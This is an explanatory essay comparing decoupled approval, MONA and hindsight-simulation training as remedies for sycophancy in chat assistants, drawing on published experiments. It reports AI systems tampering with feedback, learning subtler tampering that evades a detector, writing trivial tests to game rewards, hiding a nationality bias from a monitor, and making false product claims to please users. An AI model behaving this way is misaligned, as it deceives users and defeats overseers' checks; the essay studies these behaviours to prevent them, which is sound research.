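A developer who pools ratings from several versions of a chat assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose one version flatters 90% of the time and another 10%, and the developer collects the same number of decoupled ratings from each.

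| Version | Average rating of candour | Average rating of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Flatters 90% of the time | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Flatters 10% of the time | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Both versions pooled | 3.54 | 4.46 |

Candid answers are rated a point higher than flattering ones in each version, but flattering answers are rated higher in the pooled data because most of their ratings come from users in a generous mood. The developer could avoid this by comparing ratings only within a version or by weighting them as Q-learning does.

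### Tests in a simulated world

Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithms in REALab, the 3D environment that stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks the agent can push. In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 point each. It could also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which was worth 10 points and ended the episode. The best strategy was to gather the small apples before opening the door.

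An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent read from the blocks ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. This measure cannot distinguish deliberate interference from an accidental bump, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent has to be compared with one that gains nothing by tampering. For this comparison, Uesato and colleagues used an agent with secure rewards, which received its true reward directly and not through the blocks.

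The approval came from a neural network, not from people. The network had already learned the task with secure rewards, and it rated each queried action by comparing the action's expected future return with the average for all available actions. Its ratings were not designed to discourage tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
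| Standard, with a tampering detector in the reward | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled policy gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with secure rewards, which suggests that its remaining 6% was accidental. Decoupled Q-learning did worse, perhaps because the correction is less effective with neural networks than with a table of estimates.

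Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came before decoupling was added. With policy gradients, replacing rewards with approval and optimizing that approval one step at a time cut tampering from 78% to 18%. The standard agent went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples. The approval agents collected apples as intended but interfered with the blocks when their route passed close by. They had no incentive to seek out the blocks, because a single step earned no credit for later ratings. Decoupling also removed the incentive to tamper when they were already near the blocks.

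Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can avoid tampering more easily when it handles inanimate objects than when its task requires talking to its supervisor. A chat assistant's task always requires this, so it has an opportunity to tamper in every conversation. Myopic optimization alone may therefore do less to reduce sycophancy than it did to reduce tampering in this experiment, which would make decoupling more important.

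The figures are averages over only two training runs per agent, with 5,000 test episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. The difference between 18% and 6% is therefore probably real, but the difference between 78% and 84% means little. Returns varied by up to one point, so decoupling did not clearly improve the policy gradient agent's performance on the task.

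The detector's failure suggests that penalizing flattery may not remove it from an assistant. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labelled examples to recognize tampering. They then reduced the reward in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability exceeded one half. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained against the detector eventually found a subtler form of interference, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. This took longer to develop than ordinary tampering, so an early check would have suggested that the detector worked.

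The detector did help when added to the agent with secure rewards, which had no incentive to tamper. It reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2%. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend combining detection with a method that removes the incentive. A sycophancy penalty and decoupled approval could complement each other in the same way.

Two further experiments suggest when decoupling matters. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems with large offsets that satisfied the assumption exactly, the decoupled policy gradient agent always achieved at least 80% of the approver's return, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35% of them. In a second 3D task, decoupling had no advantage in preventing tampering. The approver had learned to avoid tampering, so its ratings already discouraged it, and all the approval-based agents tampered in only 1 to 3% of episodes.

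### From apples to language models

These results show that the method works when a program supplies consistent approval and the influence on feedback is physical, but not how people's ratings would respond. Those ratings may also break the assumption of a uniform offset because, as Uesato and colleagues note, an action can specifically raise the ratings of similar actions. The method's success in their 3D environment, which doesn't strictly satisfy the assumption either, is mildly encouraging, but pushing a block is a poor guide to how praise affects someone's judgement.

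Rating an unsent answer is also harder for a person than for the simulated approver, because the person has to imagine what would have happened if the assistant had sent it. The 3D agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far too many for people to rate. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that needed much less feedback, in which agents learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from under 15 minutes of human input.

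Language models are also often sycophantic before preference training begins, whereas the 3D agents had no earlier habits to unlearn. In the business-plan example, the average decoupled update is −p(1 − p), where p is the probability of flattery. It is −0.25 when p is 50% but only about −0.01 when p is 99%, because the assistant so rarely produces a candid answer to rate. Uesato and colleagues saw the same weakness in their two-action example, where about 5% of policy gradient runs failed because the agent initially favoured tampering too strongly and explored too little. Developers could first use anti-sycophancy training data to make candid answers more common.

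In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested a related separation by having two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, grade their own work on three tasks. When those grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming more accurate, especially on summaries, where quality is hard to define. Removing the grades from the reward reduced the inflation but left some overconfidence.

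This supports the idea that a model has less reason to distort an evaluation if it earns nothing by doing so. But the models were grading themselves, so there was no human rater to influence. The experiment also removed the grades from the reward, whereas decoupled approval would have kept ratings in the reward but taken them from other answers. Africa and Ting also warn that a model with enough awareness of its situation might inflate its grades for another reason, such as to influence whether its developers deploy it. Decoupling the training reward would not remove that incentive.

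## Can decoupled approval work in a chat assistant?

Decoupled approval can probably cancel the effect of a user's good mood, but not of a changed belief. The proof assumes that the answer sent to the user raises their ratings of all answers equally. If the assistant has convinced a user that a weak business plan is brilliant, that belief will raise the user's ratings of flattering answers in particular, including ones the assistant never sent. Other people or a model could do the rating, but they have less information about what the user needs and may favour agreement themselves. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model with decoupled approval and measured its sycophancy.

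### When flattery makes flattery look better

Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback on that same action in particular. They think it is too strong to assume, in many real settings, that an action influences the feedback on all actions equally, and their example of a personal assistant shows why. The assistant might make its user more inclined to give high ratings, or it might simplify the user's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Decoupling cancels the effect of higher ratings across the board, but not the effect of simpler preferences, because these favour particular answers.

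In the business-plan example, flattery put the user in a good mood, which added 3 to any rating. Suppose the flattery instead convinces the user that the plan is brilliant, which adds 3 only to the ratings of answers that praise the plan.

| Sent answer | Rating of a candid answer | Rating of a flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 3 | 2 |
| Flattering | 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

If the assistant sends flattery half the time, flattering answers receive an average rating of 3.5 and candid ones 3, so decoupled training favours flattery. If it sends flattery only 20% of the time, the flattering average falls to 2.6 and training favours candour. In general, the flattering average is 2 + 3p, where p is the share of sent answers that flatter, so decoupled training favours candour only when p is below one third. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still works if self-aggrandizing actions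 are rare enough, which in this example means less than a third of answers. Ordinary training would favour flattery by 5 to 3 at any share.

Candid answers can be persuasive too. A user who has understood the flaw may give higher ratings to other answers that mention it. If receiving a candid answer raised a user's ratings of other candid answers by 3, the tipping point would rise to two thirds. Decoupled training would then tend to reinforce whichever kind of answer was already common, which is a reason to reduce flattery with better training data first.

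The little evidence on how flattery affects users concerns their beliefs as much as their moods. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they had been in the right. Such beliefs can affect ratings. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which studied novices solving problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, describes a participant who brought a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic one. The participant kept the theory when the chatbot disagreed, and later rated its reliability as low because of the disagreement. This participant held the belief before the conversation, but a belief that came from the assistant could lower the ratings of candid answers in the same way.

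Decoupling also doesn't protect against text that persuades whoever reads it. In the simulated world of Uesato and colleagues, the agent could ask about pushing a block without pushing it. But a chat rater has to read an answer to judge it, so the answer can influence the rater. If a flattering answer supports its praise with invented market figures, a rater who believes the figures will approve of it, even if the user received a different answer. Myopic optimization doesn't help either, because *MONA* addresses reward hacking that takes several steps, and persuading the rater takes only one.

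### Why the starting date matters

Decoupled ratings reflect what users have come to like by the time they rate. In the business-plan example, each round of flattery raises the users' standing bias b by 0.5. After three rounds b is 2.5, and the same users' decoupled ratings favour flattery by 3.5 to 3, so decoupled training makes flattery more common.

Even an early start to decoupling may be too late, because users still receive some flattery while training reduces it. Suppose half of the assistant's answers are flattering when decoupling begins. Each round of training starts from the previous round's model and lowers the log-odds of flattery by 2 − b, which is approval of candour minus approval of flattery. Users then receive the new model's answers, and b grows by 0.5 times the share of those answers that are flattering.

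| When decoupling starts | b at the start | Flattery after 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 1 | 27% | 3% | under 1% |
| After one round of flattery | 1.5 | 38% | 27% | 62% |
| After three rounds of flattery | 2.5 | 62% | 98% | nearly 100% |

In the middle row, flattery declines for four rounds while users' tastes continue to change. Once b passes 2, users approve of flattery more than candour, and flattery starts to rise again. A developer who checked after the fourth round would think the remedy was working.

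The growth rate is invented. Real users may tire of flattery, as participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial tired of relationship-seeking models. If tastes changed more slowly, a later start would be safe. A developer who suspects that users have already changed could take ratings from people who have not used the assistant, for whom b would still be 1.

### Who should rate the other answer?

Each choice of rater removes a different part of the influence.

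| Who rates the other answer | Influence removed | What the rater cannot know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user who received the sent answer | General good mood | How the conversation would have continued | The user's time |
| Another user | Mood and beliefs from the first user's conversation | The first user's circumstances | Privacy, and the other user's time |
| A paid rater reading the transcript | The same, and users' changing tastes if the rater seldom uses the assistant | The user's circumstances, and whether the advice worked | Wages and privacy |
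| A model reading the transcript | The same, provided nobody retrains it on users' ratings | Anything that is neither in the transcript nor in its training | Computing, and checks on the judge |

Asking the same user to rate an unsent answer fits the theory most closely but is awkward in practice. Users give few ratings voluntarily, even of the answers they receive, so a developer would have to interrupt them and ask them to read a second answer. They may then act on that answer, in which case it has effectively been sent. They will also compare it with the first, and a candid answer may seem harsher after warm praise than it would have on its own.

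Side-by-side comparisons already exist and have some of the same benefit as decoupled approval. A user's good mood affects their view of both answers, so it cancels within each comparison, whereas decoupled approval needs many ratings to average it out. However, the user reads both answers before choosing, so flattery in one can still make them doubt criticism in the other.

Comparisons also don't remove users' standing preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. A language model graded how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The grader matched the majority view of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases.

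| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred, when the two differed | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 59% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% | −2.3 points |

The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. Chatbot Arena users read both answers in the same mood, so a good mood that affects both equally can't explain their preference. OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, and the model was still sycophantic.

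When paid annotators judge answers to other people's questions, their ratings are already decoupled from the users. The assistant may put a user in a good mood, but that mood doesn't affect the annotator's ratings. If such carry-over were the main cause of sycophancy, training on annotators' ratings should have avoided most of it. But in 2023, long before companies are known to have relied heavily on users' ratings, Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* traced part of the problem to existing preference data.

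Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is not a clean example, because the crowdworkers who rated the responses also talked to the models, which gave the models information about their raters. An annotator who only reads a transcript is harder for a model to target.

Community Alignment shows almost no gap, which suggests that raters don't always favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think that its annotators, who were recruited for a study of diverse values, may have judged with those values in mind, whereas Chatbot Arena users may have chosen what they liked. But the collections also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rater. In all three collections, some of the preference for agreement was justified because the user was right.

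As the importance of the topic rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena users but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. The reason may be that people especially want support on important questions of their own, while people playing a role become more careful. That explanation would favour using other raters for serious advice, but only a controlled experiment could confirm it.

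A frozen model judge can reward sycophancy if its instructions do, even though it has no mood for an answer to improve. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. For each value, they then trained a small Llama model for 1,000 steps on a judge's scores, using one rubric that emphasized the value and another that emphasized its opposite.

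Models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained with the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The difference was about a third of a percentage point after 10 steps, and further training widened it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects. Still, the reward included no user ratings, so changing the judge's instructions was enough to change how sycophantic the model became.

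Presenting the user as somebody else can reduce the pressure on a judge. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) obtains a model's independent opinion this way, by asking it to evaluate an unspecified person's action or view. A developer could likewise give a judge the business plan without revealing that its owner is waiting for a verdict.

### What an outside rater misses

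Users know things that are not in the transcript, such as whether the code ran or the advice suited their situation. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how well a model can judge answers without this knowledge. They took complaints from real conversations and had one model revise the original answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It chose the revision made with the complaint in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions and in 54% when a small one had.

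Those percentages are uncertain because another model judged which revisions had fixed the problem, and its judgments on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human's. The test on answers with deliberately inserted errors is more reliable because the errors were known. In that test, the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one. These figures can't be compared directly with a 50% chance rate because the judge could also declare a tie.

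Replacing users with outside raters removes the flattery bias but also loses useful information. A developer could pass the user's complaints to the outside rater and ignore the user's score. This would help with broken code but less with sycophancy, because a user who is delighted with a flawed plan won't complain.

Uesato and colleagues suggest making unsent answers easier to judge by letting the trained system assist its supervisor or by having systems debate. If a chat assistant helped its own rater during training, it would have another opportunity to influence the rater, so a separate helper model would be safer.

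### Long conversations and memory

Decoupling separates the answer sent to the user from the answer that is rated within a single turn. By the fourth turn, the user has read three answers, and both new candidates continue the same conversation. If the assistant praised the business plan in all three answers, a candid fourth answer contradicts the earlier ones. The user may believe the praise by then, and even a paid rater may mark the candid answer down for inconsistency.

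Myopic optimization still helps because the early praise gets no credit for the high ratings that follow it, but the praise still affects those ratings. Developers could collect ratings only on opening messages, but the assistant would get no training on how to correct itself later in a conversation. They could also generate an alternative conversation from the first turn for someone else to judge, but a simulated user would have to write the user's replies.

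Earlier conversation also affects the assistant's answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages that invited inappropriate agreement. Compared with no added context, a long conversation that revealed a user's personality made such agreement 1.7 to 2.6 percentage points more common, even if the conversation came from a different user. A long series of unrelated science, mathematics and coding questions made it 1.5 points less common.

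Stored information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different user's profile had little effect. These users were synthetic, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of context from 38 real users and also found the largest increases with memory profiles, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

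Memory lets an answer affect training long after it is sent. If flattery leads a user to describe their plan as brilliant and the assistant stores that description, it will influence both the sent and the rated answers in future conversations. Sampling the two answers independently doesn't remove this shared influence. Memory also helps the assistant recognize users who reward flattery. Williams and colleagues warn that a user could, even unintentionally, train a model through feedback to behave harmfully only with their own profile. If the same user rates the unsent answers, decoupling doesn't remove the incentive to flatter users who reward it. An anonymous rater weakens this incentive, because the user's profile doesn't reveal the rater's tastes.

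### A test that researchers could run

The closest existing experiments train models on ratings from outsiders or other models, but they do not send the user one answer and collect a rating for a different one. A direct test could adapt the action-advice simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which users who enjoy following risky advice rate later messages more highly. Researchers could train one assistant on ordinary ratings, another on the same user's ratings of independently sampled answers, and a third on ratings from a simulated outsider.

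Decoupling should do little in the therapy setting, where vulnerable users rate encouragement highly regardless of what they have just read. In the action-advice setting, the result would depend on whether a user who had enjoyed taking the risk rated a cautious answer as generously as an encouraging one. The missing experiment on carry-over could test this with real people if the flattered and unflattered groups each rated both a flattering and a candid answer. If the earlier flattery raised both ratings equally, the assumption behind decoupled approval would hold. If it raised the flattering answer's rating more, the size of the difference would show how rare flattery has to be for the method to work.

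## Should an answer be judged before the user reacts or after its consequences are known?

Judging an answer before the user reacts keeps the reaction out of the rating, but the rater has to predict how the advice will turn out. Waiting until the consequences are known removes the need to predict, but gives the answer more time to change what the user does and wants. Experiments support waiting when anyone can check the result, such as whether a purchase has the required feature. When the result is mainly how the user feels, waiting may only give flattery more time to influence the user. None of the main experiments on either method measured flattery over a long conversation.

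### Two meanings of "myopic"

"Myopic" can describe how much of the future the training objective covers or how soon the rating is made. In myopic optimization, training credits each answer only with its own rating and not with any later ones, but that rating can be made at any time. Even a quick rating can come after the user has reacted, as when someone clicks thumbs-up seconds after reading a compliment.

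Uesato and colleagues show that a learner can benefit from users' reactions even if it gives no weight to later rewards, as long as the current rating comes after the action has taken effect.

Suppose a user discusses the flawed business plan with an assistant over five turns. As before, raters give candour 3 points and flattery 2, and a user who has just read flattery adds 3 to the score. Suppose also that flattery in turn 1 makes the user's later messages more cheerful, ending in open praise in turn 5, and that anyone who reads those messages scores each of the four later answers one point higher. The table shows the lead in points that flattery in turn 1 then has over candour.

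| When each answer is rated | Training counts only turn 1's rating | Training adds up all five ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the user reacts to it | −1 | +3 |
| After the user reacts to it | +2 | +6 |

Training rewards candour over sycophancy only if the rater judges each answer before the user reacts and training ignores later ratings. Judging every answer before the user reacts isn't enough if training adds up the ratings from the whole conversation, because the first answer influences the messages around later answers and so can affect their ratings.

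Giving later ratings less weight is an unreliable substitute for ignoring them. If each turn counts 90% as much as the one before, flattery in the upper right-hand cell still leads by 2.1 points. The lead disappears only when each turn counts about 50% as much as the one before.

Developers who train on ratings of single answers are already optimizing myopically. If the ratings come from users who have read the answers, their method belongs in the lower left-hand cell, where training rewards flattery even if the assistant does no planning.

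### Approval before the answer takes effect

Uesato and colleagues describe an idealized procedure called human-in-the-loop approval. The agent describes its proposed action to a supervisor and acts only after the supervisor has scored it. The designers may also let the agent hold back if the score is too low. Even if the agent then tampers with its feedback, the supervisor has already scored that action honestly. Uesato and colleagues consider the procedure impractical and use it mainly to explain decoupled approval, which doesn't make the agent wait for a score before acting.

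A chat assistant could not wait for a person to approve every message, but it may not have to. A developer can send the answer immediately and later show an outside rater the transcript, cut off just before the user's reply so that the user's reaction doesn't affect the rating. Unlike decoupled approval, this method rates the answer the user received, so nobody has to generate or imagine an alternative. It doesn't work if the user does the rating, because they have already read the answer.

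Like decoupled approval, cutting the transcript doesn't remove the effects of earlier turns, so developers would still have to combine it with myopic optimization.

### Forecasts in place of outcomes

In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind combined myopic optimization with early judgement in *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). The approval is non-myopic because the rater considers long-term consequences, even though training optimizes only one step at a time.

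Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action a in state s that maximizes

r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and v is the expected total of all later rewards. The learner estimates v from what actually happens. MONA instead maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or a language model with written principles, but must not base the forecast on what the action went on to cause.

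*MONA* analyzes the resulting incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph that shows which variables affect which. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the current step, including the overseer's approval. An assistant can therefore still gain by persuading the rater, and *MONA* acknowledges that the method cannot prevent sycophancy in single answers.

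For the conversation about the business plan, MONA would train the first answer on its forecast alone, so the praise in turn 5 would not add to its reward. This works only if the developer treats each turn as a separate step. If the developer collects one rating at the end of the conversation, all five turns become a single step, and that rating again counts toward the reward for flattery in turn 1.

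What the overseer forecasts also matters. An overseer who accurately forecasts whether the user will be satisfied by turn 5 will favour flattery. *MONA* warns of this problem with prediction markets, whose traders might correctly predict a high reward without considering whether the agent had earned it in an acceptable way. The overseer would have to forecast whether the answer serves the user's interests, not how the user will rate it.

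### What the MONA experiments found

The DeepMind researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In a coding task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned one reward if the tests were valid and correct, and another if the program passed them. After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught it to write the same trivial test ten times. When the program was supposed to sort a list, the model tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged.

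With MONA, the model got no credit at the test-writing step for the program's later score. It earned less measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. The task was somewhat artificial because the researchers had instructed the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

The second task was closer to flattery because the model influenced a later decision through its tone. It summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points (0.7 − 0.3).

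The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher, because it had learned to describe the same finances more sceptically if the applicant was English. A monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never flagged anything. Swapping the nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but not the MONA model's.

In the third task, a game on a 4×4 grid, an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game when it detected a box going in. Each box earned a point, so an agent could score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. Heath (2026) checked the data that the DeepMind researchers had released for a neural-network version of this game in a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

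| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These figures confirm the published contrast but are not a fresh replication, since they come from the original training runs.

MONA also trained the grid agent out of an existing habit. When the agent started from a policy that always blocked the camera, unlearning the habit took about as many steps as learning the task from scratch with MONA. A chat assistant might likewise unlearn flattery, but only if its raters marked it down.

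### The price of relying on foresight

*MONA* proves that its method produces the best possible policy when forecasts are perfect, and an agent at least as good as an expert when forecasts are based on the expert's own expected results. Imperfect forecasts also worked in the grid game, but noisier ones required the agent to optimize over more steps, and the agent blocked the camera again when it optimized over too many.

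MONA loses any good strategy that the overseer can't recognize in advance. The researchers give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players thought the move was a mistake until it proved brilliant. An agent trained on their forecasts would probably not have learned it.

This problem also occurs in milder forms when a chat assistant gives advice, for example on a user's business plan. A rater may mark down criticism that upsets the user today, without foreseeing that it will save the business next year. A rater who knows nothing about the market may also miss the flaw in the plan and approve an answer that praises it, so training rewards flattery even though nobody has influenced the rater.

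In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because they expected developers to catch those systems' faults by monitoring. They recommended it for more capable systems whose strategies people could no longer evaluate. Their argument for MONA therefore applies more strongly to assistants trained over many steps than to a chatbot trained on one answer at a time.

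### Letting the consequences arrive first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, start from the opposite concern, that raters predict badly and that an assistant can make them predict worse. They train on hindsight ratings, which raters give after learning what followed from an answer. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and would expose people to bad advice, so they simulate them. The method is called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS, and takes four steps:

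1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant.
2. The user makes a decision based on the conversation.
3. A world model, here a language model that predicts what happens next, generates the outcome.
4. The user or another rater judges the assistant with the outcome in view.

Their mathematical argument compares two estimates of an answer's value. Let s be the true state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and EU(s, z) the utility the user can expect from acting in that world with that state of mind. Then

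foresight value = average of EU(s, z) over what the user believes about s,

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z) over what the world model predicts about s.

An assistant can raise the foresight value by giving the user false beliefs, but this can't raise the hindsight value if the world model isn't given the conversation.

For example, one simulated customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did. Liang and colleagues assign a utility of −1 to an unsuitable purchase, 0 to no purchase and 1 to the best purchase. A customer who believes the false claim expects a utility of up to 1 but gets −1. The honest answer leads to no purchase, and so to 0. The false claim therefore scores up to one point higher than the honest answer in foresight, but one point lower in hindsight.

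### Shopping, restaurants and courses

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. For each task, the assistant was given a list of features for three options, with some features marked as unspecified. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played a customer who had one essential requirement, asked the assistant about it, and then chose an option or none. The larger model also simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations was more satisfactory. Each task supplied 10,000 of these comparisons for training.

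Utility was measured separately from satisfaction. If a purchase met the customer's requirement, its utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest 8K television cost $1,438 and the customer bought one for $1,860, the utility was 0.77.

Satisfaction rose throughout training on immediate ratings in the shopping task, while utility fell below zero. The table gives the final averages for the small model Llama-2-7b, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO trains the assistant through a reward model, and DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

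| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that most customers bought something that did not meet their requirement, yet they rated the service near the top of the scale. With hindsight ratings, the average customer ended up better off than one who bought nothing. Another model, Llama-3-8b, showed the same pattern in the restaurant and course tasks. Immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight ratings raised utility.

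The human study is better evidence, although the participants were still pretending to shop. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States, gave each a shopping requirement and randomly assigned them to one of two assistants. Participants rated the service after deciding what, if anything, to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement and could keep or return it. Everyone then rated the service again.

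| Measurement | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only those ratings could not have told which was better. Immediate satisfaction correlated significantly with utility only for the assistant that was not trained on immediate ratings. Honest assistants may therefore make early ratings more informative, because users have fewer false expectations.

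There is less evidence about sycophancy itself. The shopping assistants mostly learned to please customers with false claims about products, to the customers' detriment, rather than with agreement or praise. Liang and colleagues also ran a standard test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences. The score was 0.685 for the original Llama-3-8b, 0.700 after training on immediate shopping ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings. The direction is encouraging because both assistants had trained only on shopping, but the effect is small.

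### When waiting helps flattery

The shopping tasks suit hindsight ratings because the customer quickly learns the one fact that determines whether the answer was good. A business plan can take years to fail. Suppose users rate flattery at 5 while their business is still going and at 1 once it has failed, and rate candour at 3 either way. If f is the share of flattered users whose business has failed by the time they rate, flattery averages 5 − 4f, so candour scores higher only when f is above one half. If 20% fail within a month and 80% within two years, flattery scores higher than candour after one month (4.2 to 3) but lower after two years (1.8 to 3).

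Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the simulation runs longer. If it covers N steps after the conversation, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(N+1) · R / (1 − γ),

where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before and R is the range of possible rewards per step. With γ at 0.9 and R at 2, the bound is 6.3 after 10 steps, which guarantees very little, and 0.09 after 50. The proof assumes that the user's underlying preferences stay the same throughout.

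A longer wait can make the rating less accurate if the user's beliefs change. If the assistant has also persuaded users that good businesses often fail because investors are timid, those whose business has failed might rate it 4 instead of 1. The average rating of flattery after two years would then be 4.2, again higher than that of candour. Rewarding an assistant for hindsight ratings therefore gives it an incentive to supply such excuses in advance.

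In the action-advice setting of Williams and colleagues, simulated users who rated risky advice knew its first, enjoyable consequences but not the important ones. Their ratings were therefore already made with a short-sighted form of hindsight.

### Long-term satisfaction as a target

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which amounts to rating answers in hindsight, using their real consequences. Unlike RLHS, this approach does not depend on how well a simulator predicts people's lives.

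Whether later judgments discourage flattery depends largely on what is measured. In the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, people's emotional responses to sycophantic or warm assistants grew stronger over several weeks, while their other ratings did not rise. A survey about usefulness might therefore count against flattery, while a survey about feeling understood, or a count of returning users, might favour it. Surveys also miss people who stopped using the assistant because they disliked it.

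A long-term score is also hard to assign to particular answers, because a user's satisfaction after a month may reflect hundreds of them. If training credits all of these answers with the final score, an early compliment can earn reward by making the user more receptive later. MONA removes this incentive. Liang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by simulating the consequences of one short consultation, which links each outcome to a particular piece of advice.

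### Do simulated outcomes keep the answer's influence out?

Simulation blocks one way for the assistant to influence its feedback, since a false claim about a television can't change whether the simulated television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model is safe in this respect, because its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. When they simulated outcomes with the assistant's own small model, utility after PPO training was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 with the much larger model.

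However, the answer still influences the user's decision, which determines the outcome the simulator generates. The formula for hindsight value reflects this, since EU(s, z) depends on z whichever beliefs about the world are used for the average. Some of this influence is desirable, because advice is supposed to improve decisions, but it also lets the assistant steer users towards decisions that the simulator overrates.

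Suppose the simulator predicts that 60% of flawed businesses will survive, but only 20% do. With the ratings above, flattery that leads to a launch then scores 0.6 · 5 + 0.4 · 1 = 3.4, which is higher than the score for candour. With accurate predictions it would score 1.8. The assistant has learned to steer users toward launches that the simulator overrates, without altering the simulator's error. A sycophantic language model might well be too optimistic about users' plans, so using the assistant's own model as the simulator could be riskier for business advice than it was for televisions.

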